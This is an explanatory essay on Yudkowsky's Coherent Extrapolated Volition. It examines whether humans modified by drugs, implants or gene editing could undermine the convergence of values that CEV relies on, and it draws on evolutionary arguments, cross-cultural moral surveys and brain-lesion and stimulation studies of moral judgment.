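# Modified Humans, Value Drift and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

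## Coherent extrapolated volition and the people it starts from

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal that programmers should give a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should start from what humankind would want if it knew more, thought faster, were more the people it wished to be and had grown up farther together, and should act on those wishes where they agree. The AI would derive the wishes from the minds of the people alive when it starts. If some of these people have by then changed themselves with drugs, implants, gene editing or other means, and their morals no longer resemble anyone else's, the AI would still have to act on what humankind would want, even though there may no longer be any one thing that humankind would want.

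### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains the word *volition* through a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but has not helped him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he wanted the diamond and chose A only by mistake. In general, a person's volition is what they would want without errors of fact and reasoning.

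Extrapolation means working out a volition from a model of the person's present mind. This step is easy to miss in the example of the boxes, because a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of teaching, answers to moral questions he cannot yet pose, and perhaps more intelligence than he has. Different possible future Freds would also write different programs. Even so, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

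Yudkowsky intended the real procedure to use a detailed model of each individual mind. The AI would estimate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into that mind or had the person think for a year, and how the person's opinions would develop over fifty more years of growing up. The AI would only predict these outcomes, and nobody would do any of this to the actual person. Yudkowsky acknowledged that most of the individual detail might not matter to the result for humankind as a whole.

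### The clauses of the definition

The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more." "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but who, after another week's thought, would see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this clause to include thinking better as well as longer. Philosophers distinguish terminal values, which are things someone wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are things someone wants as a means to something else. In both examples, the person's means are corrected and the aim stays the same.

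The clause "were more the people we wished we were" discounts motives that people wish they didn't have. Fred now decides to murder Steve, and says he has to because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind would show that he simply hates Steve and that the rest is rationalisation. It would also show that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would strengthen as he matured. If his hatred faded, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants the AI to follow what is humane. The standard still comes from Fred, because the hatred is discounted on the basis of his own wish to be free of it.

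This clause already involves a sort of imagined modification. Yudkowsky remarks that if people routinely altered themselves, we would probably treat Fred's regret after altering himself much as we treat his regret on opening the wrong box. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on an online reference site, goes further and lists better "self-control or self-modification ability" among the conditions of the extrapolation. CEV is therefore compatible with people changing, but the changes in the extrapolation are ones the person would approve of after understanding them and thinking them through, which philosophers call reflective endorsement. A real drug or implant can change someone without that endorsement.

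The clause "had grown up farther together" accounts for people's influence on one another. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to predict the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. Some of the influence people have on each other makes them kinder, so the model has to include it. Arbital's shorter list (more knowledge, more arguments considered, more self-knowledge and self-control) does not list growing up together separately. The omission could matter a good deal for a population that includes modified people, because under this clause modified and unmodified people would have a chance to persuade each other.

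The remaining clauses concern what the AI does with its predictions. If the future of humankind depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the extrapolation does not converge, and the AI should keep the options open and wait. If it does converge, the AI looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions and no strong disagreement. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so this is not a plain majority vote. The last two phrases, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", apply to the procedure itself. Under the first, the AI checks whether Fred would want a desire to count before counting it, and the second allows the procedure to rewrite itself.

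"Coherent" here means that the AI should act only on the parts of human wishes that fit together. Yudkowsky explains this in a comment preserved in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki entry from the LessWrong forum, where he denies that the word promises that human wishes will fit together, as many readers assume. Arbital gives the example that nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree forever about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone.

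Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, likens coherent extrapolated volition to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit. Sarma adds that some disagreements disappear when there is enough for everyone. Two people who each want an apple have no dispute if there are two apples. Abundance helps much less when one person's wish concerns how the other may live, or what anyone may do to a third person, and moral wishes are very often of that sort.

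### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also offers three rough measures of how well an extrapolation is going. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One, *spread*, is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on things that nobody can compute today, his volition about bananas is spread out. Another, *muddle*, is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana when given one, but would complain indignantly that he wanted one when denied it.

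*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who has it, and how firm the steps leading to it are. Box B is at a short distance, since Fred would agree as soon as he heard the facts. Sparing Steve is at a medium distance, where a volition would generally seem obvious only after long education and argument. For a long distance, Yudkowsky imagines remote future selves who value cheesecake enormously for reasons no one now alive could follow. The sign of long distance is incomprehension rather than outrage, since a person can be outraged by something he fully understands.

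Distance measures how far a person is from their own extrapolated self, not how far apart two people are. Fred and a heavily modified neighbour could each be very close to their own volitions, agreeing with them as soon as somebody explained them, and still want opposite things.

### A first procedure that may replace itself

Yudkowsky calls a procedure for extrapolating volitions a "dynamic", and he presents CEV as only the *initial dynamic*, the one the AI runs first. It has to work well enough to answer a question like "what program would humanity want to run?" The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislative procedure or no AI at all. Other people had proposed building in four great moral principles, or ten commandments, with no provision for mistakes in them. Yudkowsky wanted a design in which the rules would change now if later generations would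 predictably find them horrifying.

He acknowledged that these ideas were unsettled. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a pleasant world to live in. He left the confusion in the text and added a note about it. He also conceded that the starting point would affect the result, since different reasonable first definitions of volition might lead to different final ones.

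Self-replacement protects against errors by the programmers better than it protects against changes in the people. If the programmers define volition badly, the extrapolated population can object and replace the definition. But if the population itself has changed, the objection would have to come from the changed minds, and they may see nothing wrong.

Nobody has built a system of this kind. Arbital describes CEV as too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI, and papers from 2026 use it mainly as a point of comparison for their own proposals. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, name it as a precursor of their programme for AI that supports human flourishing, but they do not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also favour an idealised target over revealed preferences,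 but they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" and depends on solving the whole extrapolation problem. They would rather hold AI to fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. GreaterWrong notes that people often use "CEV" more loosely to mean one person's idealised wishes, without reference to AI.

### Whose minds go in

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose minds the AI uses as input. Yudkowsky would have the programmers use "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority volition decide in a later round whether to add chimpanzees. Arbital also specifies "currently existing humans" and defends this choice mainly as fair and simple, though others dispute it. Both "today" and "currently" have to mean the day somebody runs the procedure.

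The result therefore depends on who is alive that day and what they are like, and the design has no other source of moral information. When a questioner worried that CEV might put inalienable rights to a vote, Yudkowsky answered that the AI could learn of such rights only from the people who perceive them, because no other record of them exists. He also argued that the AI cannot begin with the judgment of a wiser Fred, because it needs present-day Fred's idea of wisdom to find the wiser Fred.

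Extrapolating a human mind does not guarantee a familiar result. Yudkowsky argued that although a six-month-old's genes and parents guide its growth into a human adult, the baby's own mind contains no such plan, so an AI that extrapolated that mind alone and literally might produce something quite unlike a grown person. He raised the same doubt about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, and thought the right answer was far from obvious. None of these people chose their condition, and they would be a small part of the population whose volition is extrapolated, but deliberate modification could create any number of minds that differ from the rest.

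Arbital also treats self-modification as a danger. It argues that an AI shouldn't simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that, partly because by then everyone might have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while tinkering with their own brains. CEV avoids this by starting from present minds and allowing only certain kinds of change, such as those that come from new facts, further arguments or better self-understanding. But this only protects against tinkering that happens after the AI starts. If people have already altered their minds by then, the AI takes those altered minds as its starting point.

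Arbital's argument against including every intelligent being in the universe in the base has a similar gap. Arbital says many of them might have volitions as alien as that of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat their hosts from the inside. But a human who had modified himself to have a volition like the wasp's would still be included, because he would be a currently existing human.

### Modified humans and alien morals

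A *modified human* is a person whose brain or body someone has deliberately altered in a way that affects the person's values, whether by drugs, implants, genetic change, surgery or uploading. A *baseline human* is a person without such alterations. An *upload* is a person's mind copied from the brain and run as a computer program. A hearing aid wired into the skull leaves its owner a baseline human unless it changes what he cares about. A modified human's morals need not be bad or even unusual. For example, a drug that made Fred a little more patient would make him a modified human, but no one would object to the change.

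*Value drift* is change in terminal values that does not come from learning facts or correcting mistakes. For example, someone has drifted if a new prescription makes them stop caring about pigs, but not if they stop eating meat after finding out how farmers keep pigs. Drift is part of a wider problem that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls the dynamic problem, which is that the target for an AI can change over time. This is separate from the problems of choosing a target and finding out what people want.

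A working definition of an *alien morality* is a set of morals that would still conflict with baseline human morals after both sides had learned the facts and heard each other's arguments. Morals that are merely strange, or that conflict only because someone is misinformed, don't qualify.

Suppose, as an invented case, that Fred has an implant that removes all distress at other people's pain, and with it his old hope of becoming a man without hatred. Knowing more would not restore his concern for Steve, because he already knows that Steve would suffer. Thinking faster would improve his plans. The clause about being more the person he wishes he were would once have saved Steve, but it relied on a wish that Fred no longer has. The remaining clause is growing up together, and it is an open question whether years of simulated company and argument would move a man who is indifferent to others'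 pain. If they would, his morality is odd but not alien. Otherwise, the AI's base includes a volition that no clause of the definition will correct.

The invented case rests on the assumption that modification can do this to a person, but whether it can depends on facts about brains, bodies and the sources of moral judgment. Whether such people would defeat the extrapolation is a separate question that depends on how many there are, how strongly they hold their wishes and what the AI does when volitions conflict. A few hundred Freds among billions might change nothing. Someone would also have to be able to tell an alien morality from a baseline morality that has matured. Both could look equally shocking to us, and the definition separates them only by the outcome of an exchange of facts and arguments that nobody has yet carried out.

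## Why unmodified humans are expected to agree, and why they might not

Modification can only break an agreement that people would otherwise have reached. If unmodified humans would still disagree about most moral questions after learning the facts and talking them over, CEV has a problem even without implants or gene editing. The harm modified humans could do to CEV therefore depends on how much people would agree without them, and why.

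### Genes that depend on other genes

The usual reason to expect agreement is that human brains are very alike. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, argues that this likeness follows from how sexually reproducing species evolve. A complex adaptation, such as a wing or an eye, needs many genes working together, but evolution can only add them one at a time. Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that also has gene A. While A is rare, most carriers of B gain nothing from it, so B doesn't spread. Once nearly everyone has A, B helps nearly all its carriers and can spread too. A gene C can then build on both.

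Sexual reproduction prevents such machinery from remaining confined to a minority, because every child gets a reshuffled selection of its parents' genes. Yudkowsky gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried independently by 10 per cent of the population. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, and that person would pass on only about half of them to each child. Two versions of a complex organ can't coexist for long either, since the children of mixed couples would inherit a jumble of parts from both. Birds of the same species can differ in small ways, such as how smooth their feathers are, but they all share complex organs such as wings.

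The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides use the same reasoning in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness. They argue that the complex parts of the mind must be common to the species, and that people differ in smaller things.

Yudkowsky expects everyone to share the same emotions and basic ways of thinking, except that males and females may have different emotional makeups where selection has pushed them in opposite directions. He says the sexes can differ in complex ways because neither can drive the other to extinction. As evidence of what humans share, he points to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. He also says that people in every known culture show joy, fear and disgust with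 the same facial expressions. LessWrong's wiki entry *human universal* marks this last claim as needing a citation.

All of this supports the claim that humans share psychological machinery, but it doesn't show that they would reach the same conclusions. Two people can have the same capacity for disgust and be disgusted by different things. A reader named Z. M. Davis guessed that the essay was meant to prepare for an argument that human morality is more or less objective, and Yudkowsky replied that this was not its purpose. Davis had also pointed out that whatever all humans have in common can't settle a dispute between two of them, because both sides already have it.

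### Small differences that matter

The genetic argument is also weaker than it looks. Another reader of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* objected that gene A need not be nearly universal before gene B can spread. If a fifth of the population has A, and B is harmless without it, B's average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A, which may still be enough. Some variants also do well only while they are rare, so evolution maintains a mixture. A further reader suggested that several personality types might persist in this way. These objections weaken the claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily universal", though they don't make it likely that some people have a whole mental organ that others lack.

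Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, drew attention to simpler differences in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), which summarises Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending agree that 50,000 years has probably been too short for humans to evolve new complex adaptations, but argue that minor changes can spread fast and have large effects. For example, DNA from skeletons indicates that 7,000 to 8,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk in adulthood. About a quarter of central Europeans had it 3,000 years ago, and about 80 per cent of people in central and northern Europe have it now.

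Some of the book's animal examples are more relevant to morals than milk digestion is. Male wolves form lasting pairs and work hard to raise their pups. Male dogs generally do neither, although their ancestors were wolves until about 15,000 years ago. A Russian scientist needed only forty years to breed foxes that enjoyed human company. In both cases, selection changed what the animals care about without requiring a new kind of brain.

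The evidence for similar changes in humans is much weaker. Cochran and Harpending list recent variants of genes that affect brain growth and chemical signalling in the brain, but their claims about psychological differences between human populations rely largely on guesses about past selection pressures and are highly contested. Even if those claims are false, CEV faces a difficulty here, because individuals within any population also differ. If two brothers both feel sympathy and loyalty, but one feels loyalty more strongly, they may disagree about whether to report a third brother to the police, and more knowledge wouldn't obviously change that.

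### The same machinery with different contents

Even identical brains might end up with different values. A thought experiment from the LessWrong debates describes a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as possible of whatever object it is given. If one machine receives a paperclip and another receives a pencil, they will have incompatible goals from then on. Neither has made a mistake, so no new fact or argument would reconcile them. Before a machine receives an object, there is no answer to what it would want on reflection.

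The commenter who proposed this suspected that human morality has the same kind of blanks, which experience fills in more or less permanently. For example, people from different cultures disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace. The commenter still thought that most people have similar terminal values in practice but rank them differently.

Unlike the machine, a person can question the values they learned from experience. Someone brought up to prize honour can meet people who don't, wonder why he does, and change his mind. CEV's clause about growing up farther together is meant to give the extrapolated people this kind of experience. So the machine example shows that identical hardware need not produce identical values, but it leaves open how many of their learned values people could later unlearn.

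Even a single person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essays about ethics in 2008, a reader called Marcello pointed out that the order in which someone hears arguments, and their mood when they hear them, could influence which arguments they come to trust. Small differences could then compound. Suppose Fred hears the case against eating animals on the day his dog dies, and accepts it. He will then judge every later argument about animals already believing that they matter. If he had heard the same case a week earlier, he might have dismissed it and got used to dismissing similar arguments. The two versions of Fred could end up disagreeing even if they knew the same facts and had thought for equally long. In the terms of Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred's volition about animals has a large spread.

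Yudkowsky's answer was that CEV would act only where volitions cohere, but this leaves open how much they would cohere. Another participant in the debate imagined handing the decision to a thousand simulated copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who would live together comfortably and discuss what to do until a large majority agreed. The participant accepted that small changes to the setup might lead to quite different decisions, but would be happy with one picked at random, and much happier than with a universe full of paperclips. That seems right if all the likely decisions are acceptable. But a thousand copies of one thoughtful man are far more alike than the world's population, and accepting a random pick means giving up on the idea that there is one thing humankind would want.

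A more cautious suggestion is to stop the extrapolation early. Extrapolating to a mind that is twice as intelligent and thinks for ten times as long might give a fairly stable result, even if results would diverge as the improvements grew without limit. This is a guess that nobody can test yet.

Fred could perhaps correct for the problem himself. If he found out that his view of animals depended on which day he heard an argument, he might trust the view less and go through the arguments again in another order. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) considers the hypothesis that human reflection would try to avoid such path-dependent conclusions. He regards this hypothesis as a convenient assumption that still needs evidence.

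### Where shared intuitions run out

Carlsmith's main concern is that a familiar worry about AI may also apply between humans. The worry is that an AI with slightly wrong goals would produce a nearly worthless future, through an effect called extremal Goodhart. Two standards that agree over a normal range of options can disagree when someone searches a huge range for whatever scores highest on one of them. If Fred chooses among the fruits at a market by sweetness, he will eat reasonably well. If he can choose any substance that chemistry allows and still goes by sweetness, he will pick something that is nothing like food.

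Yudkowsky uses reasoning of this kind to argue that the future must inherit human values in detail. Carlsmith asks why it shouldn't also count against other humans. People have similar bodies, genes, cognitive architecture and, to a large extent, upbringings. An AI has much less in common with them, but nobody has shown how much similarity is enough for values to converge. Carlsmith calls the idea that most humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Some of his friends would be content with a future in which people repeat one perfect experience forever, or live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost almost everything of value. If both sides kept their views after reflection, a future shaped by either side's values would be a disaster by the other's.

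Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so on that stretch it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because they shaped their theories to fit the same everyday cases, but they disagree wildly about the best possible use of a galaxy.

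People who are otherwise very similar can still disagree about values. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They share a style of thinking and often a social circle, but if each group pursued its aim without limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might disagree with each other over slightly different definitions of the best pleasure. Ordinary selfishness also divides people, since Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself. The idea that reflection would end their selfishness is another convenient hypothesis.

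Carlsmith thinks that a great many people with unlimited power would treat others far better than a paperclip-making AI would, and that every step of the argument to the contrary is open to question. But he argues that anyone who relies on human convergence should give a reason to expect it.

In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, readers offered several reasons to expect agreement. One is that people's values refer to other people's values. If Fred partly wants Steve to get what Steve wants, their aims can't drift apart indefinitely, however hard Fred pursues his own. The reader who proposed this admitted that such concern for others might not survive reflection in everyone. Some people, such as psychopaths, seem to have little of it to begin with.

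Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves and doesn't care whether anyone else goes hungry. No two of them have the same goal, but they could all agree to build an AI that feeds everyone. As with Sarma's apples, this kind of agreement works better for wishes about one's own life than for moral wishes.

Another reply is that people's moral theories may mostly rationalise instincts they share, and that a person who gained great power might sooner revise the theory than act against the instincts. In surveys, people disagree sharply about whether to endanger one life to save ten, but the reader suggested that they might behave much more alike if they held a command in which they regularly had to decide. There was no data behind this, but it is probably the best of the replies because it explains how people who argue so much can still live together.

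Charlie Steiner, whose comment gives the discussion its title, rejects an assumption behind the dispute, that people have a set of true values that can simply be read off. He argues that anyone who extracts values from a human has to make choices, such as what to do when the person says different things at different times. If he is right, whether humans converge depends partly on how the programmers define the extrapolation.

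### What people in different societies judge

For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people judged the behaviour to be good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

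In *Moral Universals* (2024), Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to another 196 societies, using software that counts morally relevant words. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor variations by region and way of life. Counting words is cruder than reading the passages, because it is better at detecting whether a subject came up than what people thought about it.

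These results are impressive, but they concern each value separately. Nearly everyone thinks that fairness and loyalty to relatives are both good. A judge whose nephew is on trial has to choose between them, and the 961 cases don't show what people in different societies would want her to do.

In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment* (2016), H. Clark Barrett and colleagues compared how much weight people in ten societies give to intentions when they judge an act. Eight of the societies were small communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine. The 322 participants heard short stories about a person who did something such as taking another's property or poisoning a water supply, and the researchers varied whether the person had done it deliberately. People in every society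 took intentions or mitigating circumstances into account, but to very different degrees. Intentions made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

A follow-up study by Rita McNamara and colleagues, *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (2019), suggests that the Yasawans were able to consider intentions. Yasawan participants judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, and local custom discourages speculation about other people's thoughts. When the researchers first had participants think about thoughts, the Yasawans judged the failed attempts more harshly instead. Someone who expects convergence can take this as good news, because a very small intervention shrank a difference between cultures. But the result also fits Marcello's objection, because what people had just been thinking about changed their moral verdict.

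Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar mixture of agreement and difference in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*. They asked people online whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill someone than pushing a man in front of it, but the share who accepted each action varied considerably between countries. The shared ordering seems to come from common psychology and the variation from culture.

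### From present judgments to extrapolated ones

These studies all recorded people's present judgments, but CEV would use extrapolated ones. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a 2008 essay from his series on ethics, Yudkowsky argues that people can be wrong about their own morals. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program whose full output the person has never seen. For example, an idealised computer with only six internal states can print more than 10^1439 ones before it stops, which nobody could guess by glancing at its instructions.

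His example is Bob, who says that abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive. He may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He may have rejected his religious upbringing as a source of moral authority without noticing that it still affects how he weighs the question. If Sally thinks that abortion is right, a survey would not show whether she and Bob share an underlying morality that one of them has misread, or have different underlying moralities and are wrong to think that they are arguing about the same thing.

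Present agreement and disagreement are both weak evidence of whether people would agree after extrapolation. People may agree now because they share an error, as most people in the ancient world did about slavery, or because nobody has asked them about the cases where they would disagree. Barrett's results may overstate the disagreement that would remain after extrapolation, and Curry's may overstate the agreement.

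It is unclear how much convergence Yudkowsky expects. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that his essays on ethics make little sense unless nearly all humans would reach similar values on reflection. Another points out that CEV's check for coherence would be unnecessary if Yudkowsky were sure they would. Yudkowsky does warn against telling another human that the two of you have nothing to argue about. He thinks that description fits a machine that makes paperclips but is an extreme thing to say about a person.

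### Which kinds of agreement modification threatens

Some agreement would survive even large changes to people's minds. Anyone who depends on trading partners has a reason to keep promises, and a modified human might keep his while he needed them. Honesty would then be an instrumental value for him, and he could abandon it if he became powerful enough to do without other people. Agreement that comes only from knowing the same facts should survive too.

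But the hope for deeper agreement depends mostly on mental machinery that people share. Fred's concern for what Steve wants, and the instincts that may underlie people's theories, come from brains that develop in much the same way. The genetic argument gives a reason to expect this similarity only in brains that evolution has produced. Asked by a reader whether the same principle applied to ideas, Yudkowsky answered that it doesn't hold for human ideas or artefacts, because people can make many coordinated changes at once. An implant or a redesigned genome is an artefact in this sense. Its designers needn't wait for gene A to spread before they add gene B, and they could give a few hundred people a complex mental mechanism that nobody else has.

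Removing a complex adaptation would probably be easier than adding one. Yudkowsky allows that a single mutation can disable a whole complex adaptation. Sotala reports that fish in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years at most, whereas 50,000 years may be too short for a new complex adaptation to evolve. Someone deliberately modifying a brain could remove one faster than evolution does.

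One contributor to the LessWrong discussion therefore expects that the extrapolated opinion of all humanity could change a great deal once people can engineer their ethical instincts. Engineering those instincts could undermine any agreement that depends on shared machinery, as the invented case of Fred's implant illustrated.

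## How changes to the brain change moral judgment

Injuries, drugs and magnetic pulses to the head can all change people's moral judgments, so there is some evidence about whether anything like Fred's implant is possible. A change to the brain could alter someone's morals by changing what they feel, how they reason, or whether they are willing to reconsider. The difference matters for CEV because it relies mainly on more knowledge and more thought to correct bad moral judgments.

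### What extrapolation could undo

Suppose Steve falls off a ladder because a neighbour sawed through a rung. If a change to Fred's brain has made him bad at working out what other people intend, he may put the fall down to bad luck and blame nobody. Fred still disapproves of deliberate injury, so the AI could correct this in its model of him by telling him what the neighbour intended, or by making him better at working it out. A deeper change to his reasoning would be harder to correct. If he no longer saw any force in the argument that he should judge friends and strangers by the same standards, he would begin any further thinking with his new idea of what makes an argument good.

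If Fred instead knew exactly what the neighbour did but felt nothing about Steve's broken leg, he would be much like the Fred with the implant, except that he might remember caring and wish he still did. One could argue that if he "knew more" the feeling would return, because a man who feels nothing at another person's pain doesn't fully know what it is like, but defining knowledge that broadly already assumes that sympathy is part of the right answer.

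A change could also make Fred so certain of his opinions that he no longer reconsiders them when someone objects. In an accurate model of him, even evidence about the neighbour would then not change his mind. The AI could treat his stubbornness as an error and remove it from the model, but CEV is supposed to base its corrections on Fred's own wishes, and he no longer wishes to be open to argument.

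### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The best evidence about how feeling affects moral judgment comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is necessary for normal social emotions such as compassion and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six such patients, who had been injured by burst aneurysms or operations to remove tumours. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the hypotheses rated their social emotions from interviews and relatives' reports, and judged five of the six severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their intellects were generally intact, with IQ scores from 84 to 143, and earlier research suggests that such patients still know the usual social and moral rules.

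The researchers also tested 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Everyone answered questions about 50 hypothetical situations. Eighteen had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas, which involved harming someone directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

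The patients differed from the other groups only on some of the personal dilemmas. Eight of the personal dilemmas were easy for the comparison groups, who almost unanimously rejected actions such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. All the patients rejected these actions too. On the 13 harder dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's baby to save several people, the patients' odds of approving the harmful act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person approved half the time, a patient would approve about 82 per cent of the time. The patients approved more often than both comparison groups on all 13. But there were only six patients, and the difference from the healthy group was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

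Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. The rule against harming people is enough to decide the easy cases. In the hard ones it conflicts with the aim of saving as many people as possible, and someone who feels no horror at smothering a baby is more likely to choose to save the larger number. Such patients do not always decide by calculation, however. In another study, patients with the same kind of damage played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. They refused unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger.

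Other research groups have found the same shift on personal dilemmas. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites ten studies, including this one, in which patients with damage to the region, other frontal injuries or a dementia affecting the frontal lobes gave more utilitarian answers. The same injury can affect reasoning as well as feeling. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, patients with ventromedial damage often judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions.

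Damage elsewhere can push judgments the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form memories. These patients approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people did, and tended to reject any action that would harm even one person. Skin measurements also showed more emotional arousal during the task.

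It isn't obvious that an AI running CEV should correct either group. A utilitarian would say the patients with ventromedial damage are right about the hard cases and everyone else is squeamish. According to *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, a person can reach a utilitarian verdict because their emotional reaction is weak or because their reasoning is strong enough to override it. In earlier research, people with more working memory gave more utilitarian verdicts on personal dilemmas. If that difference reflects better reasoning, extrapolation might bring ordinary people closer to the patients' answers.

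Such agreement could be shallow, though. One person might smother the baby despite their horror, and another because they feel none. These two might still disagree about how much comfort to give up for a stranger, since that depends more on sympathy than on counting lives.

### Magnetic stimulation and other people's intentions

In magnetic stimulation, a magnetic field at the scalp creates weak currents that briefly stop nearby brain cells from firing normally. This gives researchers more control than studying injuries does, because they can choose which area to disrupt and compare the same person with and without the disruption. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) targeted a region above and behind the right ear that is active when people think about what others believe and intend.

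In the first experiment, eight participants received the stimulation for 25 minutes and then judged the actions of characters in short stories on a scale from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In the second, 12 participants received half-second bursts as they made each judgment. MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* describes one story in which a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she crosses unharmed. Participants judged such failed attempts to do harm more permissible after the researchers disrupted their right temporoparietal junction than after stimulation of a control site. Young also told Live Science, for *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, that participants judged harmful accidents more harshly after the disruption. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, stressed that the stimulation biased people's judgments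 without completely reversing them.

Young and colleagues had predicted that the stimulation would affect the information about beliefs that goes into a moral judgment, but not the process of judging. A LessWrong commenter compared this to a stroke that leaves someone unaware of everything to their left. That person would stop condemning wrongs committed on the left, but nobody would think their morality had changed. If the comparison is right, extrapolation could undo this sort of change most easily. The participants had read what the man on the bridge knew, so the AI would need to help them use a fact they already had. A brief prompt to think about thoughts helped the villagers of Yasawa in a similar way.

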